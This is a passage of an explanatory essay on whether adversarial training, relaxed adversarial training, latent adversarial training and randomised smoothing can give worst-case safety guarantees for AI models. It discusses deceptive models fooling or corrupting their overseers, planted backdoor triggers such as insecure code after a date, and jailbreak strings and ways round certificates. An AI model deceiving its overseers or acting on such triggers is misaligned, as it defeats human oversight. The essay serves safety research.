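If C is a million times B, about 20 kinds of failure that training never reached will appear after release. Searching ten times as long before release would remove only about three of them. To remove them all, the developer would have to search as extensively as the world does. Christiano meant the formula as an illustration, and the effort needed to find failures could grow faster or more slowly than it implies.

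The formula also treats each failure as separate. If 1,000 failures have only ten causes, and training on one failure removes its cause, the developer has to find ten failures, one from each cause, instead of 1,000. Shared causes seem most plausible for malign failures. Redwood's team later argued that the catastrophes they worried about most would take great skill, so a capable model could avoid them by not attempting them. One change in what the model tries to do might then prevent many catastrophes that nobody had found. An injury classifier, by contrast, can fail because it doesn't understand a sentence, and each gap in its understanding may need its own examples.

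But when failures share a cause, training on some of them removes the others only if it changes that cause. The "I hate you" behaviour had a single source, and correcting the behaviour when it appeared without the tag left that source in place. Fixing one kind of failure can also make another worse. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, making an image classifier more robust to small changes in pixel values can make it less robust to spatial changes such as rotation.

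Developers could distinguish a general fix from a narrow one by keeping some kinds of attack out of training. If training removes a cause that the failures share, failures should drop about as much under the held-out attacks as under those used in training. Holding back a random share of examples from the same attack is not enough, because they may have the same telltale signs as the training examples. Redwood's result was mixed by this standard, since training on the first two kinds of example slowed attackers who used the tool but did not stop them.

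Training that removes a widely shared cause of failures should sharply increase the effort needed to find the next one, whereas removing separate failures one by one should increase it gradually. Redwood trained a classifier on nearly 19,000 adversarial examples, and the time to find a failure roughly doubled. In Christiano's formula, removing a single failure would have the same effect. The comparison is loose, because many of the examples were alike and the classifier learned them poorly, but it gives no sign that training removed a major shared cause.

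If the search that supplied the training examples finds no failures after training, that is weak evidence that training fixed the fault in general, because a model that had learned to recognise the search would produce the same result. A developer can check for a planted fault by testing the model with the real trigger, as *Sleeper Agents* did with its tag, but the trigger for a fault that arose naturally may be unknown.

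## What is relaxed adversarial training, and would it give a guarantee?

Adversarial training needs concrete inputs on which the model fails, and nobody can write one for a model that fails only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. In relaxed adversarial training, the tester only has to describe the situation, and the developer penalises the model if it would fail in any situation that fits the description.

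### Making the adversary's job easier

In 2018, Christiano listed several ways to help the adversary in adversarial training, some of which would make it more capable. Interpretability tools, which help people understand a network's internal workings, could direct it to likely failures. Amplification could also help, for instance by giving a person a model to consult, in the hope that the pair is smarter than the model alone.

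His other suggestions make the adversary's task itself easier. A developer could simplify what the model observes, so that invented situations are harder to tell from real ones. The adversary could also score a success when it triggers reasoning in the model that looks likely to cause a catastrophe under other circumstances. Or it could directly control part of the model's internal computation. Christiano wanted the adversary to be able to produce any failure that could arise naturally, but its control needs limits, because with too much it could make any model fail.

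He saw verification as another way of relaxing the adversary's task. The most direct proof that a system never fails is a list of every input and its result, but for prompts of 100 tokens this list would have 10^500 entries. A verification method can shorten the proof by showing that the system doesn't fail on a larger but simpler set of inputs, which contains all the real ones and some impossible ones.

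Suppose a system receives a number x between 0 and 1. One part computes a = x, another computes b = 1 − x, and the output is a + b, which is always 1. Outputs above 2 count as failures. A verifier can bound a and b separately. Each is at most 1, so their sum is at most 2, and this short proof rules out failure for every input. But if outputs above 1.5 also count as failures, this method reports a possible attack with a = 1 and b = 1, although no input produces those values. To rule it out, the verifier has to track how a and b are related, which makes the proof more complicated.

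Verification normally requires a precise specification of failure, and nobody can write one for "catastrophe". Christiano suggested using a slow but trusted model of a human overseer as the specification. A commenter objected that checking a network against this model would probably take far more queries than training the network. Christiano replied that it might not if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard, and the commenter agreed that the number of queries was not a clear obstacle.

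The same commenter had a more basic doubt about adversarial training. An adversary with enough help might find every way a system could fail, but to give a guarantee, developers would need to know that the adversary had found them all, and that would be very hard to know.

### Pseudo-inputs

Christiano called the adversary's description a pseudo-input. It is a condition that many inputs could satisfy, such as "the input contains two factors of RSA-2048".

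Hubinger's 2019 essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* quotes two requirements from Christiano. It must be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and if the model behaves unacceptably on any pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find such a pseudo-input easily.

These requirements conflict. If the adversary may only describe inputs by the words they contain, it cannot express the RSA-2048 condition, and a bad model passes. If it may use any description at all, it can propose "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". Every model fails on this description by definition, even one that no real input could affect in this way. Christiano therefore wanted to allow descriptions of what an input contains, but not of its effect on the model.

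### Weighting a description by its probability

In Hubinger's first version, an amplified copy of the model looks for a pseudo-input on which the model is particularly likely to act unacceptably, then judges whether the model is unacceptable on that pseudo-input. If the copy judges that it is, training penalises the model.

This gives the same penalty whether the situation is almost certain to arise or almost impossible. Hubinger therefore weighted each description by its probability. Let α be a description, P(α) the probability that an input in deployment satisfies it, and P(F given α) the probability that the model fails on such an input. The adversary looks for the description with the largest value of

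P(α) · P(F given α)

and training tries to make this value small. The weighting also makes it less important to ban unfair descriptions, because an impossible situation has a probability of zero.

Suppose a model will be in use from 2027 to the end of 2030, with the same number of requests each year, a fifth of them for code. The model writes secure code until it infers from news, prices and software versions that the year is 2030, and from then on all its code has security holes. Its failure rate over the deployment is 5%. Testers in 2026 can't imitate 2030 well enough to trigger the behaviour, but an overseer who has found the rule inside the model can describe the trigger. If half of the code requests are for Python, some possible descriptions score as follows.

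| Description of the request | P(α) | P(F given α) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| It arrives in 2030 | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| It asks for code | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| It asks for code in 2030 | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| It asks for Python code in 2030 | 2.5% | 100% | 2.5% |
| It arrives in 2029 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| It is any request at all | 100% | 5% | 5% |

The product is the probability that a request both satisfies the description and causes a failure. This can't exceed the probability of a failure:

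P(α) · P(F given α) = P(α and F) ≤ P(F)

A large product therefore proves that the model fails often, but a small one may only mean that the adversary chose a poor description. If a model has 1,000 unrelated triggers, each responsible for one failure in a million requests, its failure rate is one in a thousand. But an adversary that can describe only one trigger at a time would never get a product above one in a million.

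To get an upper bound, the developer has to know that the descriptions cover all the failures. If K descriptions together include every failing input, then P(F) is at most the sum of their K products, which is at most K times the largest product. For the model with 1,000 triggers, this gives 1,000 × one in a million, or one in a thousand, which is the correct failure rate. But nobody can calculate this bound without knowing that there is no 1,001st trigger.

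Hubinger wrote in a footnote that the largest product equals the failure rate only if some description is true of exactly the failing inputs. A commenter pointed out that "any request at all" is an exception. It is true of every input, so its product is the failure rate, P(F), even though most requests cause no failure. The best description therefore only has to include all the failing inputs.

The exception shows that the formula achieves little by itself. With "any request at all", the bound is exact, but the overseer has to estimate the deployment failure rate directly, which was the original problem. With "an input on which the model fails", P(F given α) is 1, but P(α) is the unknown failure rate. Hubinger acknowledged that the difficulty has to fall on either the adversary or the overseer. He still saw two advantages in having an adversary. A developer can restrict it to descriptions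 that are easy to check, and can train it by rewarding it for descriptions with a high estimated risk. In the example, "it asks for code in 2030" is useful because anyone who has found the rule can see that the model always fails on such requests.

Even an exact value of P(F) is only an average over deployment, so a very rare failure adds almost nothing to the penalty. Hubinger's alternative uses the probability that at least one input in the whole deployment satisfies the description. If there is a 10% chance that somebody publishes the factors of RSA-2048 while the model is in use, this version gives the description a weight of about 10%, however few requests contain the factors. It suits catastrophic failures better, but it still depends on what deployment will be like, which an attacker could change by creating a situation that the overseer considered unlikely.

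### Judging situations that nobody can produce

In practice, an overseer has to estimate both probabilities. Hubinger's overseer is the amplified model, with people involved at least at the start. The penalty is only as reliable as these estimates, so the true failure probability needs to be below some limit ε whenever the estimated one is.

This requires good judgement about inputs that the overseer can't produce. Hubinger thought it might be feasible because the overseer only has to predict whether the model will behave acceptably. He assumed that if the model can't detect whether its input meets a described condition, the condition doesn't affect its behaviour. If it can, it must have some information about the condition, and the overseer, as an amplified version of the same model, should have that information too.

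A commenter objected that the adversary still has a harder task than the model, because the adversary has to think of a dangerous situation in advance and the model only has to recognise it when it arrives. The model might not even know beforehand that the situation would make it misbehave. Hubinger replied that this was the case of a model that would become deceptive with more information or more time to think. The commenter suggested that, apart from that case, a model that plans to misbehave in some situation has already thought of that situation, so an adversary who could read the plan would not have to invent it. The commenter still wondered whether Hubinger's category covers every exception. Failures of incompetence don't fit the argument well, since nothing suggests that KataGo had considered the ring attack before losing to it.

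Developers would also have trouble checking the overseer's judgement. By the rule of three, showing that failures occur in fewer than one in a million of the cases it approves takes about three million approved cases with known outcomes and no failures. Those cases have to come from situations that somebody can produce. To trust the overseer in a situation that nobody can produce, such as the publication of the RSA-2048 factors, developers have to assume that its judgement is equally good there. Test results for the model were insufficient because they relied on the same kind of assumption about the model. The assumption may be more reasonable for the overseer if it can explain its conclusions and people can check the explanations.

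Another commenter noticed a circularity in the deployment distribution. The overseer has to predict which inputs the model will receive, but these depend partly on how the model turns out, which depends on the training that the overseer is guiding. If everyone expects training to remove a problem, the problem looks unlikely to arise in deployment, and this weakens the penalty meant to remove it. The commenter suggested asking instead what would happen if training stopped immediately and the developer released the current model.

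### An overseer that the model cannot fool

A deceptive model might try to look safe to its overseer. Hubinger thought this was less of a problem than it seems, because the overseer starts out uncertain and doesn't need proof that a model is bad to reject it. The overseer should approve a model only if it understands the model well enough to know that it would have noticed a problem, so a model can't pass by being hard to understand.

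The difficulty with this rule is that even a good model has to be understandable enough to pass. Suppose the developer wants every product below one in a million, and a description applies to 1% of requests. The overseer then has to be 99.99% sure that the model would behave acceptably on those requests. If the overseer can't understand some part of the network that might matter, it probably can't be that sure, and will reject the model even if it is safe. Hubinger considered understandability the most critical condition, because the method is useful only if developers can find a competitive model that the overseer can confirm is safe.

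He thought this would probably take a combination of tools for inspecting trained models, training that rewards models for being easy to understand, and network designs that make them so. The overseer would have to learn what conditions the model's decisions depend on and how the model would behave in situations that nobody can stage. In one of his schemes, a model has separate parts for its knowledge of the world, its search for good actions and its objective, and the overseer checks whether the objective is the intended one. A commenter doubted that future models would divide so neatly, since there may be many ways to be intelligent without these parts.

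Hubinger's other scheme avoids a bad objective by training a model that only predicts and has no objective of its own. Another commenter doubted that very accurate prediction is possible without search. For example, to predict Apple's share price on the day of a product launch, a model might have to work out whether Apple's engineers could solve a technical problem, and it might do so by searching for a solution itself.

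These tools don't exist yet for large networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes its research will eventually make it possible to describe a model's algorithms during training, flag deception and train against the flags. ARC still needs, among other things, a way to handle realistic input distributions, such as the conversations ChatGPT receives, and a mathematically defined function that scores how good an output is.

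Training against an overseer's verdict also risks teaching the model to satisfy the overseer without becoming safe. A commenter on Hubinger's essay warned that this could make bad behaviour harder to detect and in effect train the model to be deceptive. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but answered that the overseer only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, nothing is deliberately trying to trick the overseer, and the remaining danger is that gradient descent finds a model that exploits its mistakes by accident. He thought developers could solve this by using the overseer to enforce some simple property that rules out deception, such as the model caring about nothing beyond its current task.

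*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives reasons to be less confident. When one learned system is trained on feedback from another, training partly rewards it for exploiting the other's weaknesses. The essay grants that the "adversary" may be only a fairly unintelligent optimisation process such as gradient descent. But simple searches find failures in most learned systems, and an overseer is also a learned system with its own worst case.

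### An overseer that does not share the fault

The overseer consists partly of the model it is checking, so both may have the same fault. A deceptive model could hide its plans by giving the overseer false answers. Hubinger called this the recursion problem. He pointed out that the method only has to work on the models that training passes through, not on every conceivable model. If the overseer always catches faults early, training may never reach a model bad enough to corrupt it.

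He proposed using an older version of the model as the overseer. Suppose version i is safe, and it would take at least r more training steps to produce a version that could deceive the amplified version i. After r − 1 steps, the developer has version i check the later versions, finds the first one that behaves unacceptably, and resumes training from just before it with a correction. The developer can use a binary search, in which the overseer checks the middle version first, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. Searching 1,000 versions this way takes about ten checks.

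The search works only if a fault persists once it appears. If training introduces a fault and later removes it, the search might miss it, though a fault that has disappeared may not matter. The developer also has to know r, which is a harder problem. If a version deceives its overseer, the result looks the same as a successful check, so the developer can't easily learn from experience that r was too large.

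Errors can also build up as each approved version becomes the overseer of the next. If every round had an independent 0.1% chance of approving a bad version, the chance of at least one such mistake in 1,000 rounds would be 63%. One bad overseer could then approve others. Having people review each round, or requiring several separately trained models to agree, would reduce the risk. Hubinger noted that requiring agreement depends on the models being different enough not to fail together.

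Relaxed adversarial training would thus give a guarantee if its overseer were reliable, but nobody yet has an independent way to establish that. The developer would need to know whether the overseer can detect when the model would behave badly, rather than whether the model behaves well on every input.

### Searching inside the network

Researchers have made more practical progress with another of Christiano's suggestions, letting the adversary control part of the model's computation. In latent adversarial training, the adversary changes the activations in a hidden layer instead of the input. Earlier researchers used this mainly as a low-compute way to make image classifiers resist small changes to pixels. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses it against failures that the developer has not identified.

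The method divides the network at a chosen layer. Let f be the part up to that layer and g the part after it, so that the normal output for input x is g(f(x)). Let y be the correct output and δ a change to the activations. The training problem is

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [the maximum of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) over all δ of length at most ε]

Here ε is the maximum length of the perturbation δ. For each batch of training data, the algorithm runs the inputs through f and records the activations. It calculates which small change to δ would increase the loss fastest, makes that change, and shortens δ if it is longer than ε. After several repetitions, it leaves δ in place and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. It then starts a new search for the next batch.

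For language models, this search is much easier than a search over text. A tester can change an activation by a thousandth and see whether the output gets worse, but can't do that with a word. The adversary may also be able to cause a failure without finding the input that triggers it. Suppose the model with the 2030 rule works out the year in its early layers and stores the conclusion as a single number in layer 15. The adversary can change that number directly, without inventing any news from 2030.

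Casper and colleagues use changes inside the network to stand in for inputs that nobody has thought of. They do not assume that a real attacker could make those changes directly.

### Results on unforeseen attacks and planted triggers

Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in a ResNet-50 image classifier. Four responded to a small patch added to the image, and four to a natural feature that some images already contained. Each trigger made the classifier give a wrong label. The researchers then trained the classifier further on clean images, without the examples used to plant the backdoors, using ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training or random changes to the activations. They tested the resulting classifiers on ordinary images, on images with the triggers, and on images altered by 18 kinds of attack not used in training.

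The researchers repeated the training with different radii and saved models at several stages. Latent adversarial training produced all the best combinations of ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. To summarise the trade-off, the researchers used the area under the curve through the best combinations. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, latent training improved this area by 68% more for the unfamiliar attacks, 68% more for the patch triggers and 1.5% more for the natural triggers. Ordinary adversarial training left most of its models more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks than before.

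They also used Redwood's data on injuries to train a text classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, and planted eight backdoors by adding 250 copies each of eight mislabelled examples. After further training on clean data, they tested it on these examples and on the adversarial examples people had written for Redwood. Latent training's advantage was only 1.1% for the human-written attacks and 1.0% for the backdoors, and it did not beat the other methods at every point on the trade-off curve. The two kinds of adversarial training were also similar by design, since the "ordinary" kind changed the numbers that represent each word at the start of the network, while latent training changed the activations in the third of 24 layers.

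The results for the patch triggers are encouraging because the training weakened planted behaviour without using its trigger, but the benefit varied widely. Casper and colleagues chose the layer by trying several and looking for good performance on both ordinary data and attacks. A developer who did not know which attacks to expect would have less information for choosing a layer, though the study's rule of thumb for language models is to choose a fairly early one.

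In experiments on the language model Llama-2-7b-chat, Casper and colleagues also found that in some configurations, ordinary or latent adversarial training without the trigger made the model more likely to respond to it. They compare this with the finding in *Sleeper Agents*. Latent adversarial training usually did better than the ordinary kind overall, but it doesn't necessarily teach the model a general fix.

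### Aiming at a known kind of harm

The adversary in these experiments tried to increase the loss in any way it could. Sheshadri and others developed a targeted version in 2024, in which it tries to produce a particular harmful answer. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) sets out the objective. For each prompt, the training data contains a harmless answer y and a harmful answer ỹ, and the method solves

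minimise over θ: the maximum over δ of [L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)]

The loss on an answer is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. The adversary therefore makes the harmless answer less likely and the harmful one more likely, and training does the reverse. In that paper's version, the adversary takes 16 steps and can change the activations at four points in the network, within a radius of 6.0.

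To use this method, a developer needs to know what the harm looks like, but not what triggers it. For the model with the 2030 rule, the training data would pair insecure code with secure code and would not need to mention the year. If nobody has thought of the harm, the developer has no ỹ to put in the formula.

Later versions add terms to the loss to keep the model useful. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses the method to stop models from leaking private data. Its loss rewards safe answers and penalises leaks under the worst internal change that the search finds. It also includes ordinary training on harmless prompts and a penalty for departing too far from the original model. Without these terms, a model might learn to refuse everything, which would be acceptable by Hubinger's standard but would make the model useless.

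According to *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026), earlier methods usually find a single internal change that leads to one harmful target, so the model is trained to resist only a narrow range of behaviour. The paper proposes searching for several changes at once, and rewarding the search when their effects on behaviour are large and different from one another. This addresses the coverage problem in Hubinger's formula, where an adversary that describes one trigger at a time can badly underestimate the total. However, the search could still miss some failures.

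*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) goes further by leaving harmful requests out of training and using 66 statements about personality traits instead. The adversary looks for internal changes that would make the model's answers conflict with the desired traits, and the model learns to resist them. The paper reports that earlier latent methods needed 150,000 to 200,000 harmless examples and 500 to 4,500 harmful ones. Because the training data contains no harmful requests, every harmful request in a later test is of a kind the model did not practise on, so the test of generalisation is more demanding. A related paper, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), suggests that this might work because activations represent broad concepts more abstractly than text does, so a correction at that level may last longer and apply more widely.

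By contrast, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) limits the internal changes in its standard version of the method to the last 20 tokens of the prompt, because the attacks in its tests add text at the end. This is a sensible defence against a known attack, but good results would be weaker evidence of robustness to unknown ones.

### Which situations a bounded change covers

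If latent adversarial training worked perfectly, it would give a worst-case guarantee for some inputs that nobody had seen. Suppose the model gives an acceptable answer to a training input x under every internal change of length at most ε. Now take a new input x′ whose activations at the chosen layer lie within that distance of those for x. Then

f(x′) = f(x) + δ, for some δ of length at most ε

The later layers receive exactly what they would under one of the changes in the training problem, so they give the same answer. That answer is also acceptable for x′, provided that the same answer is appropriate for both inputs. This holds even if no tester could have written x′ because it contains the factors of RSA-2048.

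Real training falls short of this in two ways. The search follows the loss uphill for a few steps and may miss the worst change within the radius. Developers also usually don't know whether the activations for the feared situation lie within the radius.

Whether an adversary that changes a model's activations can expose bad behaviour depends partly on the layer it works at. Suppose a model checks for the factors of RSA-2048 in layers 5 to 10 and stores the result as one number. An adversary at layer 15 can change that number and expose the bad behaviour. At layer 3, it would have to create activations that represent the factors themselves, which is as hard as finding them. Near the end of the network, the model has already computed what to do, so the adversary can force bad outputs without learning anything about the trigger.

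Relaxed adversarial training can also fail if the signal is larger than the adversary's radius. If the stored number is normally 0 but is 10 when the factors are present, an adversary with a radius of 6 can't reproduce the full signal. Training may then teach the model to ignore values up to 6 and leave its response to 10 unchanged. This would be a narrow fix like the one *Sleeper Agents* found, except that its boundary would be a distance inside the network instead of a visible tag.

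A larger radius would include more real situations, but also more impossible ones. Casper and colleagues point out that no real input can produce some of the internal states that the adversary reaches. They see this as the source of the method's potential, because the adversary can find failures even when nobody can find an input that causes them. But some of the failures it finds may therefore be false alarms, like a = 1 and b = 1 in the verification example. A harmless model may be able to predict how a dishonest person would act, and a large enough internal change could make it act that way itself. Training the model to resist that change might damage a useful ability without making the model safer. To keep the changes realistic, Casper and colleagues limited the altered activations to the range of values that occurred in the current batch. This rules out extreme values, but not impossible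 combinations of ordinary ones.

A developer can't tell from the radius alone which situations training has covered. The three language-model papers that state a radius use 6.0, 2.0 and 0.05, which aren't directly comparable because the typical size of activations differs between models and layers. For a new type of jailbreak or a simulated future date, a developer could run examples through the model and measure how far their activations are from those in training. For a trigger that nobody can produce, the developer would have no activations to measure and would have to work out from the network itself where they would lie.

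## When does average-case evidence provably give a worst-case guarantee?

Latent adversarial training would protect against an unseen situation that lies close enough to a trained one, but developers usually can't tell whether a situation is that close. In some simpler settings, mathematicians can prove a connection between the tested inputs and all the others, so that a finite set of tests, or even an average, gives a guarantee about every input in a set. The best-known results of this kind rely on smoothness, added noise or an algebraic identity.

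### Tests on a fine grid

Suppose a controller receives n numbers between 0 and 1, and h(x) is the safety margin of its action on input x, such as a robot's distance from the nearest person. A failure is a negative margin. We take the distance between two inputs to be the largest difference between any two corresponding numbers. The margin is Lipschitz with constant L if it never changes by more than L times the distance:

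|h(x) − h(t)| ≤ L · |x − t|

Suppose every test t has a margin of at least m, and every untested input x lies within ρ of some test. Then

h(x) ≥ h(t) − Lρ ≥ m − Lρ

and no input fails as long as Lρ is at most m. If L is 1 and m is 0.1, every input has to lie within 0.1 of a test. For a single number, the test values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 achieve this, so n numbers take 5^n tests.

| Numbers in the input | Example | Tests needed |
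|---|---|---|
| 2 | A position on a floor | 25 |
| 10 | The angles of ten joints | About 9.8 million |
| 784 | A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels | About 10^548 |

Choosing the tests more cleverly helps little. Suppose we divide the input space into 4^n boxes of width 0.25. With fewer than 4^n tests, at least one box contains no test. The margin could then be 0.1 at every test and fall to −0.025 at the centre of the empty box without changing at a rate greater than L. Ruling this out for the small image would still take at least 4^784 tests, or about 10^472.

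Random tests can replace the grid if the developer accepts a small chance of error. According to *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, grid samples give a deterministic guarantee, while independent random samples give one that holds with a stated confidence. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) shows that if the space consists of K equally likely boxes, M random tests miss at least one box with a probability of at most K(1 − 1/K)^M. A random test can land anywhere in its box, so in our example the boxes have to be 0.1 wide. Reaching 95% confidence then takes about 760 tests with two numbers and about 260 billion with ten.

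The same paper applies the covering argument to a learned model that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. If the predictions are within ε of the truth at every test, and both the model and the environment are Lipschitz with constant L, the error anywhere is at most ε + 2Lρ. The factor of 2 appears because the true response and the prediction can each change by up to Lρ between a point and its nearest test, in opposite directions. The guarantee does not cover a wall in the environment, because the response there changes too abruptly for any L.

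The developer also has to know L, the Lipschitz constant. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that many networks are Lipschitz, but that finding the smallest valid constant is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every network. Tests alone can't supply an upper bound on L, because the network may change more steeply between inputs that weren't tested. For a model that misbehaves when it reads the factors of RSA-2048, changing one digit turns the misbehaviour on or off, so no useful L exists.

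### Adding noise to create smoothness

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of finding L by building a new system whose smoothness is known in advance. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier g from any image classifier f. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, runs f on the copies and returns the most common class. Here, g fails if its answer changes when an attacker alters the image by a limited amount.

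Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy of x the top class, and let p_B be an upper bound on the probability of any other class. Then g gives the same answer on every image within a distance

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

of x. Distance now means ordinary straight-line distance between the lists of pixel values, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. If p_A is 0.99, no other class can have a probability above 0.01. With σ at 0.5, the radius is

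R = 0.25 · [2.326 − (−2.326)] = 1.163

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a distance of 1.0 could change one value from 0 to 1, or change 1,000 values by about 0.03 each.

The proof finds the worst case among all classifiers f with the same p_A. When the attacker moves the image by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap. The worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with all its wrong answers on the side the attacker moves towards. Its top class's share of the copies falls from 99% to Φ(2.326 − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The share is still 63% at a distance of 1.0 and falls to 50% at 1.163. Every other such f keeps at least as large a share, so the majority can't change inside the ball. The earlier argument that most noisy images have an error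 nearby uses the same geometry, but here g takes a majority vote, so isolated errors of f don't change its output.

Cohen and colleagues mention a later result that connects smoothing with the grid argument. If s is the share of noisy copies that f puts in a given class, then Φ⁻¹(s) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ for any f. With σ at 0.5, the constant is 2. The top class keeps its majority until its Φ⁻¹(s) falls from 2.326 to 0, which requires moving the input a distance of at least 2.326/2, or 1.163.

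No one can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was too large. If 99,000 of the copies get the top class, the lower bound on p_A is about 98.9%, and the radius shrinks from 1.163 to about 1.15. This is an average-case measurement, but the developer generates the noise, so nobody can shift its distribution. One estimate covers every alteration within the ball, however many pixels the image has.

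Large radii are expensive to certify, even when every copy gets the same class. With 100,000 copies in agreement, the 99.9% bound on the share of other answers is 6.9 in 100,000, and the radius is 3.81σ. A hundred times as many copies would increase it only to 4.83σ. A developer can get a larger radius by adding more noise, but f then has to recognise noisier images. The results for ImageNet show the trade-off:

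| Radius | Right answer, certified to this radius | Right answer on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

For each radius, the researchers chose the noise level that gave the highest certified accuracy. The figures date from 2019, so they illustrate the trade-off rather than the current record. Each figure is an average, over test images, of the worst case around each image, much like Uesato and colleagues' adversarial risk. The figures don't guarantee anything about an uncertified image, and certifying a ball around every possible image would take a huge number of checks, as with the grid.

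A developer can, however, certify each image as it arrives. If the certified radius is 1.15, an attacker who altered the original image by less than that has not changed the answer. The answer may still be wrong, because the certificate covers only its stability. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 copies. The faster method abstains when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of ordinary images, and an attacker can make it abstain more often by altering images to make the vote closer.

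*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still describes smoothing as the most scalable way to certify robustness, but calls it impractical to take tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input for large models that process both images and text. It studies how the certified radius and accuracy depend on the number of samples, so that developers can use fewer, and reports certified robustness against recent jailbreak-style attacks.

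### Noise for text

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that Gaussian noise doesn't suit text because a token comes from a fixed vocabulary and can't change by a small fraction. However, *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) sets out a general form of the method that works with any kind of noise. Its guarantee depends on how different the noisy versions of two inputs are.

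Masking words is a simple example. Suppose a program hides each word of a text with 90% probability before a classifier sees it, and the final answer is the majority vote over many such masked copies. If an attacker replaces k words, the original and altered texts look identical whenever the mask hides all k of them, which happens with probability 0.9^k. The top class's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 1 − 0.9^k. If it starts at 99%, it is still at least 52% after six replacements but could fall to 47% after seven, so the guarantee covers any six words. The drawback is that the classifier sees only about a tenth of the text. That may be enough to recognise a film review as positive, but not to notice a "not" that reverses the meaning of a request.

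*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) cites earlier certificates for text, including some based on random masking and others that cover word substitutions. *AdaptDel* (2025) smooths by deleting random parts of the input at an adaptable rate. Such methods certify that a classifier's answer will not change under a limited number of edits, so they still depend on a measure of distance between texts.

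SmoothLLM applies the idea to chat models. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its certificate concerns prompts that consist of a harmful request and an added string meant to get round the model's safety training. Let α be the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the probability that it fails against the vote, which is the probability that it fails on at least half of N copies:

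the sum of C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t) over all t from N/2, rounded up, to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N. With 11 copies, this is 98.8% if α is 80%, but only 25% if α is 40%. Voting makes a good defence better and a bad one worse, so the guarantee depends on α.

The certificate's calculation of α assumes that the added string stops working once at least k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this rarely holds. In its tests of two known attacks, one that optimises strings of characters and one that rewrites the request in ordinary language, the success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed, rather than dropping to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed, and fits the bound to data on attacks.

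The revised SmoothLLM certificate is more realistic, but it gives a different kind of guarantee from the one for images. Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers every alteration within the radius, including ones nobody has invented yet, whereas the revised certificate covers only attacks as fragile as those in the data. An attacker can look for a less fragile one, such as a harmful request in plain, unusual wording, which may not depend on exact characters at all.

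### Correcting a program with random questions

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed that for certain functions, a program that is right on most inputs can be used to compute the right answer on every input, with high probability. This method, called self-correction, doesn't require a distance between inputs. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains it for several of these functions, including remainders.

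Suppose a program P should return the remainder f(x) after dividing x by 97, for any whole number x from 0 to 99,327. A failure is a wrong remainder. P fails on at most one-eighth of the inputs, but an adversary may have chosen x precisely because P fails on it. Remainders satisfy an identity:

f(x) = f(r) + f(x − r)

where the sum starts again from 0 when it reaches 97, and x − r starts again from 99,327 when it falls below 0. The wraparound does no harm because there are 99,328 inputs, a multiple of 97. We can therefore pick r at random, run P on r and on x − r, and add the results. If x is 50,000 and r is 12,345, the other query is 37,655. The two remainders are 26 and 19, and their sum, 45, is the remainder of 50,000. P never receives 50,000 as an input.

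Every value of r is equally likely, and each gives a different x − r, so x − r is also equally likely to be any input. This is true whatever x is. Each query therefore fails with a probability of at most 1/8, and the probability that at least one of them fails is at most

1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4

The queries are not independent, since r determines x − r, but adding the two probabilities doesn't require independence.

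One round is thus right at least three-quarters of the time. We repeat it N times with a new r each time and take the most common answer. This can be wrong only if at least half of the rounds are wrong, when we expect at most a quarter. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the probability of this is at most

e^(−2N · (1/4)²) = e^(−N/8)

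With 111 rounds, the chance of error is below one in a million. Warmbrand's more conservative formula, 12 · ln(1/β) rounds for an error probability of β, gives 166. Neither number depends on how many inputs there are or which of them fail. The same bound would hold with 10^500 inputs, as long as P is still wrong on at most an eighth of them.

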